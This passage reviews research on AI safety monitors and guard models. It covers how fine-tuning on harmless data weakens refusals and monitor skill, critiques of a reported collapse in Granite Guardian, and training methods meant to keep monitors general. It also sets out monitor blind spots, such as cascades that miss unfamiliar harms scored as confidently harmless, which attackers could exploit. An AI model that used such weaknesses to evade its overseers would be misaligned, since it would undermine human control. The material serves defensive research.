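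### Partial losses of visual features

Filus and colleagues tracked visual features in image classifiers and distinguished two kinds of inactive feature that were hidden rather than lost. A linear translation of the activations made some features active again, while others stayed inactive but a classifier could still detect them.

The translation is h_old ≈ W·h_new + b. The researchers fitted the matrix W and the vector b on training images and applied them to test images. The translation can undo a rotation, stretch or shift of the activations, but it can't restore a distinction that has disappeared.

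After ordinary training on five new kinds of image, one network's accuracy on the five it had learned first fell from 93.3% to 66.9%. Translating the activations restored most, but not all, of the accuracy of a probe trained before the new task. The remaining gap suggests that some information had become weaker or harder to read. A monitor's ability could likewise be partly hidden and partly damaged.

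### Chat models that stop refusing

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of this kind on language models. It examined 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The harmless training data covered general instructions, programming, mathematics and medicine. In 84 versions, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points.

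These models might no longer distinguish harmful requests, or they might distinguish them and answer anyway. To find out, Cao and colleagues trained linear probes on each original model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. They read the activations at two points: the last token of the request, and the last token before the answer, after the formatting that hands the turn to the assistant. They measured the separation between the two classes as

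d′ = (m_h − m_b) / s

where m_h and m_b are the probe's mean scores for harmful and harmless requests and s is their pooled standard deviation. Dividing d′ after fine-tuning by d′ before it gives the share of the separation that remains. The table shows medians.

| Probe and position | Refusal weakened | Refusal kept |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, end of request | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Frozen, just before the answer | 0.38 | 0.87 |
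| New, just before the answer | 0.67 | 0.95 |

At the end of the request, the frozen probe's AUC was at least 0.9987 in every version, including one that answered 91.7% of harmful requests, so the models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones even when they rarely refused them. Just before the answer, harmful requests had shifted towards the harmless side. The AUC was still at least 0.981, but in the models with weakened refusal the frozen probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at its original threshold. A new probe recovered only part of the separation, so the information at that point had both changed form and weakened.

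Fine-tuning also changes this last position in ways unrelated to harm. A frozen probe for request length kept 58% of its separation there in the models with weakened refusal and 72% in the others. The harmfulness probe followed the change in refusals much more closely.

The results at the end of the request were near-perfect partly because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections. On requests from other sources, the probes were less accurate even on the original models, and the models with weakened refusal kept a median of 84% of the separation. Telling harmful requests from ordinary ones is also much easier than applying an unfamiliar policy, so a monitor could pass this test and still have lost the ability to make finer distinctions.

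### Guard models that miss unsafe tool use

Guard models can also hold information that their verdicts don't reflect. In *Agent Safety From Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) compared pairs of agent transcripts with identical messages and final actions. Only the description of the tool the agent called was different, and in the unsafe version it lacked information.

Jiao and Anderson measured how often the unsafe transcript in a pair received the higher score. Scores from three guard models' own outputs did no better than chance. The researchers then took the average difference between the activations for unsafe and safe transcripts and used it to rank pairs they had left out of the average. This method was right up to 94% of the time. Its accuracy fell to near chance when they edited the description of a tool that the agent never called, so the method wasn't merely detecting missing text.

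In general-purpose models, the same method was correct up to 98% of the time, so guard training seems to have left most of this information in place. Because the study doesn't report the starting models' own verdicts on the pairs, it's unclear whether guard training hid an ability those models had, or whether neither they nor the guards ever learned to express the distinction.

The signal was strongest in the middle layers and weaker near the output, so a tester who reads only the last layer may underestimate what a model has kept. The direction in the activations that marked unsafe tool use was nearly perpendicular to the one that marked openly harmful content, and each direction ranked pairs of the other kind less accurately. A probe for one familiar harm can't show whether a model still represents the others, so a tester needs a separate probe for each ability.

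A classifier that reads a fine-tuned monitor's activations can outperform the monitor itself. Jiao and Anderson fully fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on six collections of agent transcripts. On held-out transcripts from the same collections, the fine-tuned model's F1, averaged over the safe and unsafe classes, was 84.2. A classifier that combined activations from several of its layers scored 86.5.

### Centred kernel alignment and the Fisher separation score

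*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced centred kernel alignment (CKA) for comparing neural networks. CKA measures how similarly two models arrange the same texts in their internal representations. Unlike probes, which need labelled examples and each test for one kind of information, CKA needs no labels.

Suppose a tester has *n* texts. Each row of the matrix X holds the starting model's activations for one text, and each row of Y holds the fine-tuned model's. The products K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ are tables of how similar each text is to every other in each model. The tester centres both tables so that every row and column averages zero:

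K̄ = HKH and L̄ = HLH, with H = I − (1/n)**11**ᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix and **11**ᵀ is a matrix of ones. In the form that Shenfeld and colleagues give, CKA is then

CKA = Σᵢⱼ K̄ᵢⱼ L̄ᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ K̄ᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ L̄ᵢⱼ²)

A CKA of 1 means the two tables have the same pattern, and 0 means their patterns have nothing in common. Rotating all the activations together, or doubling them, does not change CKA.

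CKA can overstate or understate how similar two models' representations are. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses an upward bias that appears when the activations have many more dimensions than there are samples. Each text then resembles itself far more than any other, so the diagonals dominate both similarity tables and make them look alike even if the models have nothing in common. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that irrelevant noise can lower CKA between otherwise identical representations. CKA may also need a lot of data to give stable values. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), most versions stabilized only with about 10,000 images.

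The Fisher separation score does use labels. It divides the distance between the average harmful and average harmless activations by the spread within the two classes:

FS = ‖μ_h − μ_b‖ / (σ_h + σ_b + ε)

The vectors μ_h and μ_b are the class averages, σ_h and σ_b are the average distances of the texts from their own class average, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose two harmful texts have the activations (5, 4) and (5, 8), and two harmless texts have (2, 0) and (2, 4). The class averages are (5, 6) and (2, 2), which are 5 apart. Every text is 2 away from its class average, so the score is 5 / (2 + 2) = 1.25. If fine-tuning halves all the activations, the distance falls to 2.5 but the score stays at 1.25, because the spread has halved too.

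Classes can have a low score without overlapping. If the harmful texts are at (1, 10) and (1, −10) and the harmless ones at (0, 10) and (0, −10), the score is only 0.05, but a linear probe could separate them perfectly using the first coordinate.

### Three guard models tuned on harmless instructions

*When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a finished monitor loses its skill at safety when it is trained further on harmless data. Most research on fine-tuned monitors covers the reverse case, what a general model loses when it becomes a monitor. The researchers fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions with written answers, using LoRA at rank 8 and three passes through the data.

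They then gave each guard 20 harmful prompts and searched its output for keywords. Outputs that neither refused nor complied counted as ambiguous. The internal measurements below come from the last layer.

| | Granite Guardian (2B) | Llama Guard 3 (8B) | WildGuard (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 85% → 0% | 5% → 15% | 35% → 5% |
| Ambiguous outputs | 15% → 100% | 90% → 75% | 65% → 90% |
| CKA with the original | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
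| Fisher separation score | 0.68 → 0.00 | 0.62 → 0.47 | 0.97 → 1.01 |
| Distance between class averages | 12.19 → 0.00 | 12.34 → 9.97 | 11.03 → 7.94 |

Hossain and colleagues propose a "specialisation hypothesis" to explain Granite's collapse. They suggest that safety training concentrates a guard's knowledge of harm in a few directions of its activations, which makes classification efficient but brittle, because further training that disturbs those directions destroys the skill. They computed the 32 directions that best captured the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, and 77% of the change in Granite's activations lay within them. They also point out that refusals fell by only about 55 points when other researchers trained general-purpose models on Alpaca.

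WildGuard changed differently. The distance between its class averages fell by 28%, but the spread within the classes fell by slightly more, so the Fisher score rose. Hossain and colleagues suggest that training disrupted the step that turns activations into a decision. If so, WildGuard kept its ability, but its outputs no longer showed it. They recommend that developers track CKA and the Fisher score during fine-tuning, and they propose a training penalty to protect the safety directions.

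### Reasons to doubt the collapse

The keyword search does not work well for guards such as Llama Guard 3, which *ProbGuard* (2026) describes as mapping text to a discrete safety label. A correct label contains no refusal phrase, which probably explains why 90% of Llama Guard's outputs were ambiguous before any further training. After that training, its refusals rose from one prompt to three, which does not suggest a loss of safety.

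Alpaca trains a model to answer instructions in free text, so a guard fine-tuned on it may stop giving labels. That could by itself explain why 100% of Granite's outputs were ambiguous, which Hossain and colleagues treat as a sign of complete internal collapse. A company adapting a guard to medicine or law would more likely use labelled examples from that field, which would preserve the label format.

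A larger test of WildGuard has the same weakness. WildGuard's attack success rate on four sets of harmful prompts rose from 9.2% to 17.1%, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. If the judge assessed WildGuard's text as a chatbot's reply, the rise may show that the guard had begun to answer requests, but not whether it could still classify them.

Granite's internal results could be evidence of the collapse that doesn't rely on keywords, but they look suspicious. After fine-tuning, its CKA, Fisher score and distance between class averages were all 0.00, and so was the cosine similarity between its old and new activations. A layer whose recorded activations were all zeros would give exactly these values. CKA is also biased upward in small samples, and with the 64 samples used here, even unrelated activations would normally score well above zero. A numerical failure during training or measurement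 is therefore a plausible explanation. If the zeros are real, the model no longer distinguished any prompt from any other, which is a more general breakdown than losing the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts.

Such a breakdown would also be surprising after training this mild. Hossain and colleagues used a tenth of the learning rate that Cao and colleagues used with LoRA, for a similar number of steps, and none of Cao and colleagues' models lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. However, the two groups trained different parts of their models, and Hossain and colleagues also compressed the weights to 4 bits.

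The samples were also small. Each refusal rate is based on 20 prompts, so WildGuard's fall from 35% to 5% is a change from seven refusals to one. The internal measurements used 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts, but only 38 of the harmful and 20 of the harmless prompts were distinct. The harmless prompts were all factual questions, so wording or topic could account for some of the separation between the two sets.

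The measurements would give the specialisation hypothesis little support even if they were accurate. The 77% figure measures where Granite's activations moved, not how concentrated its knowledge of harm was before fine-tuning. If the new activations were zeros, the figure reflects only the original activations. Granite was also the smallest of the three guards, so its size could explain the difference.

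Guards aren't clearly more fragile than general-purpose models, which can also lose most of their refusals after fine-tuning. After Cao and colleagues fully fine-tuned the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmless instructions, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 0.7% to as much as 84.4%. That change is almost as large as Granite's 85-point fall in refusals, though the training and scoring methods differed, so the comparison doesn't show that the two are equally fragile.

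Hossain and colleagues also took their main measurements at the last token of the last layer, close to where a model forms its output. Cao and colleagues found the separation weakest just before the answer, and Jiao and Anderson found the signal strongest in the middle layers. Hossain and colleagues saw little change halfway through the guards' layers. A probe at that depth could show whether Granite still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. Comparing the probabilities Granite assigned to its label words, regardless of the text it then wrote, would show whether that information still reached the output.

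## Training methods meant to keep general understanding

A remedy for narrow training has to make the monitor better at its task without teaching it to ignore the prompt or rely on shortcuts. Developers have tried changing the training data, limiting which weights training can alter, and dividing the work among several models. Most then tested whether the monitor could handle a new policy or an unfamiliar kind of input, but few tested its general language abilities.

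| Method | Tested on | What the tests covered |
|---|---|---|
| Adding instruction-following examples | Monitors | The training task, changed questions |
| Varying the policy | Monitors | Unseen policies |
| Many written policies, with reasoning | Monitors | Unseen rules, ordinary safety |
| Several forms of one case | A guard model | New formats and policies, ordinary safety |
| Probes and retrained last layers | Monitors | New jailbreaks for one kind of harm |
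| Training the output layer first | Image classifiers | Unfamiliar images |
| Averaging old and new weights | Image classifiers | Unfamiliar images |
| Penalising changes to safety activations | Guard models trained further | Responses to harmful prompts |
| Expert models behind a router | Guard models | New sources, added harm categories |

### Adding instruction-following examples

A developer can train the monitor on ordinary instructions as well as labelled transcripts. Martin and Roger combined 3,000 labelled agent transcripts with 200,000 general instructions. They discarded the answers that came with the instructions and had each Qwen3 model write its own, because another model's answers would also have taught it a new style.

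Using the model's own answers probably helps to protect its old abilities. If the answers *y* are a fair sample of what the starting model π₀ would write for an instruction *x*, the average loss of the model being trained, π, is

−Σ_y π₀(*y* | *x*) log π(*y* | *x*) = H(π₀) + KL(π₀ ‖ π)

The entropy of the starting model's answers, H(π₀), stays constant throughout training, so the loss can fall only if the KL divergence falls. Shenfeld and colleagues linked this divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from the starting model, to forgetting. The instruction examples pull the model back towards its old behaviour on ordinary requests.

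A monitor's label is a single token, while the average answer to an instruction had about 4,000. The full dataset contained 3,000 graded label tokens and about 800 million graded answer tokens. Training usually averages the loss over all the graded tokens in a batch. If Martin and Roger shuffled the transcripts and instructions together, a batch of 64 examples would hold about one transcript and 63 instructions, so the label would be one of roughly 252,000 graded tokens. In a batch of transcripts alone, each label would be one of 64. Shuffling did weaken the classification training, as expected from these numbers.

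They found two ways around the problem. One was to do all the classification training before the instruction training. At all three model sizes, the resulting model classified about as well as one given only classification training. The other, tried only on the 8-billion-parameter model, was to multiply the loss on each label by 125. In the batch above, the label would still carry only about 0.05% of the total weight. That may be enough because the model wrote the other answers itself and has little to learn from them.

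The gains from classifying first lasted much better in the 235-billion-parameter model than in the 8-billion one, though Martin and Roger couldn't afford to repeat runs at the larger size. Most guard models are small, so their developers should check that the gains last. The instruction phase largely corrected overflowing and sticking, but it also made training far more expensive, since nearly all of the 800 million tokens were there to preserve abilities the model already had.

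### Varying the policy

Instruction data teaches a model to follow prompts in general. Augmented Policy Training, which Liu and colleagues developed after finding that guards had trouble with new policies, teaches it to follow the policy in particular. It makes a second copy of each of the 24,096 Aegis training examples with a different policy, in one of two ways:

- **Deleting categories.** The developer removes between one and five categories at random and renumbers the rest. If the prompt is unsafe, at least one of the categories it violates must remain, so it stays unsafe.
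- **Editing definitions.** For a safe prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet either rewrites the closest category so that it forbids the prompt, or writes a new category that does. The label changes to "unsafe". If the prompt is so ordinary that no sensible rule would forbid it, the policy stays as it was and the developer deletes categories instead.

One safe prompt asked whether it would be fine for humans to eat any animal. Claude added a category on the ethical treatment of animals, which made the prompt count as unsafe. Editing produced 7,752 such reversals, 4,788 of them with a new category. About 30% of the new categories concerned manipulation, and the others included impersonation and academic dishonesty.

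The finance policy was again the main test. Half of its prompts are harmful, so the published precision and recall are enough to calculate the false positive rate.

| Model and training | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, plain fine-tuning | 0.55 | under 1% | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, varied policies | 0.78 | 9% | 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-2B, no fine-tuning | 0.72 | 5% | 0.81 |
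| Gemma-2-2B, plain fine-tuning | 0.61 | 2% | 0.75 |
| Gemma-2-2B, varied policies | 0.81 | 20% | 0.80 |

Training on varied policies helped Llama, which had started out poor at the task, but did little for Gemma, which had started out well. Llama caught many more violations with a moderate increase in false alarms, and its F1 on the familiar Aegis policy stayed at 0.87. Gemma's F1 recovered almost to its level before any fine-tuning, but its false positive rate was about four times as high. Gemma gave the right verdict on about 80% of the finance prompts, no better than after plain fine-tuning and slightly below the 83% it scored originally. On Do-Not-Answer, where every prompt is harmful, its recall fell from 0.74 to 0.64 with plain fine-tuning and to 0.57 with varied policies.

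Both models improved at naming the violated category. On the finance policy, Llama's F1 for this task rose to 0.39, from 0.02 after plain fine-tuning, and Gemma's rose to 0.34, from 0.01. Deleting categories changes the codes of the remaining ones, so a model can no longer rely on memorised codes.

Liu and colleagues also tried each change on its own with Llama. Deleting categories raised finance F1 from 0.71 to 0.77, and shuffling their order raised it to 0.73. Editing definitions alone produced a model that flagged every finance prompt, possibly because every example with an edited policy was labelled "unsafe". The model could have learned that any policy other than the standard Aegis text, including the finance policy, means "unsafe".

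Deletion adds 4,138 safe examples with altered policies, which weakens that shortcut but doesn't remove it. In the combined data, about 83% of the examples with an altered policy are unsafe, compared with 51% of the originals. This may be why both models raised more false alarms on finance, but it doesn't explain Gemma's lower recall on Do-Not-Answer.

A developer could also balance the data by turning unsafe examples into safe ones. Liu and colleagues decided against rewriting definitions for this purpose, because a harmful prompt often violates several categories and a language model could easily miss one. Llama Guard's developers used a simpler method and deleted every category the prompt violated. Combining the two methods would be an obvious next experiment, but it would need a new test policy because Liu and colleagues used 800 other finance examples for validation while developing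 their method.

### Many written policies, with reasoning

Augmented Policy Training varies a single safety policy, whereas the DynaGuard models were trained on policies mostly unrelated to safety. Hoover and colleagues wrote about 500 rules by hand, used language models to expand them to 5,000, and combined them into 40,000 policies for imaginary businesses. A typical policy had a few rules, but the longest had around a hundred. Language models then wrote conversations in which a chatbot followed or broke the rules.

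Labelling the conversations was difficult because even strong models make mistakes when they check a long policy all at once. Hoover and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o judge each conversation against one rule at a time, and marked it as a violation if it broke any rule. They then trained the guard to reach the same verdict from the whole policy. Human reviewers agreed with 92.6% of the labels in a sample weighted towards harder cases.

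Training began with labelled examples, a third of which included written reasoning before the verdict, and continued with reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model writes several answers to the same case, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, if correct answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and three of four answers are correct, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of about 0.58, and the wrong one gets about −1.73. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely, and a KL penalty helps keep the model close to a reference copy.

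The results for Qwen3-4B show what each part of the training contributed. Both columns are F1 scores.

| Training data and method | WildGuard (safety) | New business rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 26.7 |
| Business policies, labels only | 53.2 | 75.9 |
| Business policies, reasoning and reinforcement learning | 68.0 | 75.4 |
| Safety data, reasoning and reinforcement learning | 79.6 | 33.3 |
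| Half of each, 40,000 labelled examples | 77.2 | 66.7 |
| Half of each, 80,000 labelled examples | 74.5 | 71.8 |

Training on varied policies accounts for nearly all the improvement on new business rules, since a model trained only on labels did as well as one that also learned to reason. Reasoning and reinforcement learning mattered more for transfer to a different subject, raising the safety score by about 15 points even though the business policies contained no standard safety categories.

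The table also shows a trade-off between safety and business rules. With 40,000 labelled examples, replacing half of the business policies with safety data raised the safety score by 9 points and lowered the business-rule score by almost 9. Doubling the data recovered more than half of that loss but lowered the safety score by nearly 3 points. A developer with a fixed budget has to decide whether mistakes on safety or on business rules matter more.

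The finished 8-billion-parameter guard scored 73.1 on the new business rules when it reasoned before answering and 72.5 when it didn't. Qwen3-8B, its starting model, scored 60.7. An operator can therefore skip the slow reasoning and keep most of the improvement.

Hoover and colleagues also gave the guard instructions from IFEval as if they were a policy. When another model, Ministral-8B, broke one, the guard explained the mistake and Ministral tried again. Ministral's accuracy rose from 57.3% to 63.8%, while feedback from three other guards left it unchanged or slightly lower. This suggests DynaGuard could apply instructions very unlike safety rules. But the experiment didn't include feedback from Qwen3-8B without the guard training, so it doesn't show whether that training strengthened the ability or only left it intact.

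### Showing one case in several forms

A monitor also has to recognise a familiar harm in a new format. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and had a language model rewrite each one as a longer conversation, as a record of an agent using tools, and as a record of several agents working together. The rewrites and the original prompts and responses made about 8,500 training examples. Many cases had both safe and unsafe versions in the same format, so the monitor couldn't infer the label from the topic or format alone.

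They fully fine-tuned Qwen3Guard-0.6B, which was already a guard model, with a loss that had three parts. The ordinary part rewarded correct labels. A contrastive part encouraged the model to represent different forms of the same case in similar ways. If z_i is the model's summary vector for one example, scaled to length 1, and z_p is the vector for another form of the same case with the same label, this part of the loss is

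−log [exp(z_i · z_p / τ) / Σ_a exp(z_i · z_a / τ)]

The sum covers the other examples in the batch, and τ is a constant set to 0.07. The loss is small when z_i points in nearly the same direction as z_p and away from the rest.

The remaining part compared the model's confidence on one form of a case with the probability it gave the correct label on another form, and penalised excess confidence twice as heavily as too little. Suppose the model is 95% confident about an agent transcript but gives the correct label a probability of only 60% for the matching conversation. After an allowance of 5 percentage points, the excess is 0.30 and the penalty is 0.2 × 0.30² = 0.018. If the two figures were reversed, the penalty would be 0.009.

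| Model | Agent transcripts (F1) | Agent policies (F1) | Business rules (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| Trained on the new forms, ordinary loss only | 46.7 | 55.0 | 65.5 |
| UniGuard, with all three parts | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |

The average gain was 45 points. Ordinary training on the new, varied examples supplied 32 of them, and the special losses added the other 13. The starting guard scored very low on the two agent tests because it missed nearly all the violations. Some of the gain may come from flagging agent transcripts more readily, and Pham and colleagues don't report AUC, which would help test this.

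Other evidence suggests that the model did learn to connect different forms of the same case. For each example held out from training, the researchers found the other example that the model represented most similarly. This was another version of the same case 3% of the time before training, 43% after training, and 18% after training without the contrastive loss.

UniGuard performed almost as well as Qwen3Guard on eight familiar tests of prompts and responses, with F1 falling by 0.35 points on average and about one point at most. Pham and colleagues describe this as avoiding catastrophic forgetting. The result shows that a guard can learn new formats while losing little of its existing safety skill. However, they didn't test how much general ability Qwen3Guard had lost when it was first trained as a guard, or whether their own training restored any of it.

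### Leaving the serving model unchanged

Training a monitor as a small addition to the model already serving users avoids damaging that model. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) compared two such additions with separate guard models. One was a linear probe, and the other was a copy of the model's last layer, retrained to judge prompts. The original layer still produced the answers users received. All the monitors learned from about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons.

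How a probe combines its readings from different tokens made a large difference. Suppose a message has 1,000 tokens, of which 10 in a row score 0.9 and the rest 0.1. The average is only 0.108, so a long harmless text can hide a short harmful request. A moving average of the form

EMA_t = 0.5 s_t + 0.5 EMA_(t−1)

where s_t is the score at token *t*, climbs to almost 0.9 by the end of the harmful passage. The probe uses the highest value reached anywhere in the text. In the tests, this probe performed between separate guards that needed about 2% and 9% of the serving model's computation. The probe that used a plain average did worse than the smallest guard.

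The retrained layer did slightly better than a guard that needed about 25% of the serving model's computation. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers gave no clear further improvement. On validation data like their training set, the partly retrained models had a much higher loss than other models that did equally well on the tests, which included new kinds of jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to the larger model underneath, and it also fits the theory of feature distortion.

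Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini and Anthropic's later *Constitutional Classifiers++* applied the idea in production systems. LoRA-Guard, an earlier design from 2024, added LoRA matrices to a chat model and switched them on only for moderation, so the model answered users with its original weights.

These methods protect the serving model, but they don't make the monitor more general. A linear probe for biological weapons can't take a new policy as input. To cover another harm, the developer needs new labels and another probe, though adding the probe takes little compute once the labels exist. The tests also used attacks written against other systems, so they don't show how well a probe would resist attacks written specifically to fool it.

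### Staying close to the starting model

When a developer needs to train the whole monitor, training the output layer first should reduce feature distortion. In the small example from the theory section, training only the output weight made the model right on both inputs. This brought the error to zero, so training all the weights afterward changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues tested this two-step method on image classifiers. The resulting classifiers were slightly more accurate on familiar images than those trained with full fine-tuning alone, and about 10 percentage points more accurate on unfamiliar ones.

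The method is more relevant to monitors with a new classification layer, such as UniGuard, than to guards that answer with existing words.

Averaging weights can be done after training. If θ₀ holds the starting model's weights and θ₁ the fine-tuned ones, the developer uses

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

with α between 0 and 1. Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues introduced this method for image classifiers in 2021. It improved accuracy on unfamiliar images by 4 to 6 percentage points over earlier methods, without making the classifiers worse on familiar ones.

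For a monitor trained with LoRA, averaging means replacing W₀ + BA with W₀ + αBA, so a developer can try many values of α without retraining. In the invented example of sticking, the starting model gave log-odds of −4 that a user was French, and monitor training added 7. If the effect were roughly proportional to α, setting α = 0.5 would add only 3.5, bringing the log-odds to −0.5, and the model would again answer "no". Lowering α would also weaken what the monitor had learned about cyberattacks, so the developer would have to measure both abilities at each value.

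Hossain and colleagues instead constrain the activations during training. Their method is meant for a finished guard that a company wants to train further, and was their answer to the collapse they reported in Granite Guardian. Before that training, they run the guard on 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts and find the 32 directions in its activations that best capture the difference. They then add a penalty to the loss:

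Σ_ℓ ‖F̂_ℓ ⊙ U_ℓᵀ(h_ℓ(x; θ) − h_ℓ(x; θ₀))‖²

- h_ℓ(x; θ) and h_ℓ(x; θ₀) are the current and original activations for a safety prompt *x* at layer ℓ.
- U_ℓᵀ picks out how far the activations have moved along the 32 safety directions.
- F̂_ℓ gives each direction a weight, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists item by item.

If two directions have weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and the activations move 0.2 along each, the penalties are 0.09 and 0.01. The method resembles elastic weight consolidation, but it restrains activations instead of model weights. Hossain and colleagues call the direction weights Fisher weights, but they calculate them from the squared size of the activations in each direction, not from gradients as elastic weight consolidation does. A direction can therefore get a large weight because its activations are large, even if the guard's verdict hardly depends on it.

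Before further training, Granite Guardian refused 85% of the harmful test prompts. After it, the model refused 75% if the penalty was used and none if it wasn't. WildGuard's refusal rate fell from 35% to 20% with the penalty and to 5% without it. In a larger test, 9.2% of attacks succeeded against WildGuard before the further training, compared with 3.6% afterward with the penalty and 17.1% without it.

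The weaknesses of the collapse experiment, including the keyword scoring and the 20 test prompts, apply here too. The penalty trains the guard to keep its activations steady on the same safety prompts that the researchers used for their internal measurements, so good results on those measurements are partly a direct effect of the training. More importantly, Hossain and colleagues report no score for the new task, and a strong enough penalty could preserve a guard's old behaviour simply by stopping it from learning anything. They also did not test general language abilities. The penalty does not directly protect other skills, because the 32 directions describe only the difference between harmful and harmless prompts.

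### Expert models behind a router

Another approach is to let each model be narrow and use several of them. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes RouteGuard, in which a router selects which of five expert guards should examine a conversation. The experts cover agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. Each has 0.6 billion parameters and identifies only the violations in its own area. The router can call several experts, or none if the conversation looks safe.

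Mo and colleagues combined nine datasets into a collection of 32,460 conversations with a shared list of 15 harm categories. They held out two of the datasets as new sources and trained every system below on most of the remaining data.

| System | Familiar sources, F1 for unsafe | Familiar sources, category F1 | New sources, F1 for unsafe | New sources, category F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.3 | 70.5 | 36.9 | 19.2 |
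| Fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 8B | 90.5 | 68.8 | 66.1 | 28.9 |
| RouteGuard with an 8-billion-parameter router | 91.5 | 71.0 | 66.3 | 30.4 |

Dividing the work among experts made almost no difference on familiar sources. On new sources, RouteGuard did far better than the single Qwen3Guard model but only about as well as the single Llama Guard model. The comparison with Qwen3Guard is the fairer test of the design, because RouteGuard's router and experts all come from that family. Still, a developer could have got much the same result by starting with a single Llama Guard model. Every system also became much worse at naming the violated category.

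Specialisation helped most where the task was most distinctive. The expert on agent safety scored 94.4 in its own area, compared with 80.6 for a single model of the same size. For non-violent misconduct, the single model was slightly better. However, the design depends on the router, because no expert examines a conversation that the router classifies as safe.

### Cascades and confident mistakes

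A cascade has the same weakness, because the slower general model sees only what the fast specialist passes on. Cunningham and colleagues give the cost as

total cost = cost of first stage + *f* × cost of second stage

where *f* is the share of harmless inputs that reach the second stage. They leave out harmful inputs because these are rare in real traffic. If a probe needs 0.1% of the serving model's computation and passes 5% of harmless inputs to a monitor as large as the serving model, the total is 5.1%. In their tests, the best cascades cost less than a tenth as much as using the large monitor on everything, with no significant loss of accuracy. Some were slightly more accurate than the large monitor alone, because the first stage had already cleared harmless inputs that the second would have flagged.

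This works when the specialist gives uncertain scores to the cases it would get wrong, but it often scores unfamiliar harms as confidently harmless. For example, a monitor might start from a log-odds of −5 and add to it for each sign of harm it has learned. A harmful message with none of those signs stays at −5, which is a 0.7% probability of harm, and a shopping list might get the same score. The score measures how much the text resembles the harmful training examples, and includes no separate warning when the text is unlike anything in the training data.

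The general model never receives such a message, so its better understanding can't help. If the specialist clears everything below its threshold and leaves the final decision to the general model, the cascade's recall is

(share of harmful inputs passed on) × (share of those that the general model catches)

If the specialist passes on 60% of the harmful inputs in a new form and the general model catches 95% of those, the cascade catches 57%, and even a perfect second stage would raise that only to 60%. One of Majhi and colleagues' simple classifiers confidently labelled 72% of malicious prompts from new sources as harmless, so a cascade that accepted its confident labels would have caught at most 28%. Cunningham and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit this by looking for messages on which the weaker model is confident.

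Better calibrated confidence helps somewhat. Pham and colleagues reduced calibration error, the average gap between a monitor's confidence and its accuracy, from 43 to 8 percentage points on the three unfamiliar tests. They also chose a confidence threshold meant to let the monitor decide at least 80% of cases alone. On those tests, UniGuard decided 73 to 78% alone, while a version trained without the confidence penalty decided 34 to 42%. An operator could therefore predict the second stage's workload much more accurately with UniGuard.

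UniGuard still made many confident mistakes. On the agent transcripts, its F1 was 75 on the cases it decided alone. The version without the penalty scored 88 because it decided fewer and easier cases alone. Calibrating the monitor on synthetic examples didn't make its confidence reliably predict which unfamiliar cases it would get wrong.

Lowering the specialist's threshold for passing cases to the general model will catch more harmful ones, but the general model will have to review more cases. An operator can also send the general model a small random sample of the cases that the specialist confidently classified as harmless. This won't stop most of the missed harm, but it can reveal a kind of harm that the specialist never passes on.

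### Adding a new harm category

To cover a new harm, a monitor that follows its policy well may need only a new definition in the prompt. If it still misses the harm, the developer has to retrain it, and training only on the new category risks making it worse at the old ones. For example, the F1 of Majhi and colleagues' small model on toxic comments fell by half after training on jailbreaks.

The usual protection is replay, in which the developer mixes some of the old training examples with the new ones. The old examples should include harmless texts and several policies as well as known harms. Otherwise the monitor could keep its recall on the old categories while its false positive rate rises.

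Mo and colleagues tested a version of replay by adding their five areas of harm one after another. For each new area, they trained a new expert, left the existing experts unchanged and retrained the router on 20% of the data from all the areas so far. RouteGuard kept more of its ability to name violations than single models fine-tuned on each new area in turn.

That comparison favours RouteGuard, because its router was trained again on old examples and the single models weren't. Some of its advantage may come from this replay rather than from separate experts. A fairer control would fine-tune a single model on the new area together with the same 20% sample. If that model did as well, a company could avoid running a router and a growing set of experts.

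Replaying old safety examples also preserves only the skills those examples test. It can help a monitor keep its ability to label hate speech or self-harm, but not its ability to answer a new question about the same text, which Martin and Roger's monitors failed to do. The replayed data must include general instructions to preserve that ability too. A developer who no longer has the original instruction data can use Martin and Roger's method, which needs only a set of instructions and a copy of the starting model to write the answers.

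## How to test a fine-tuned monitor for lost understanding

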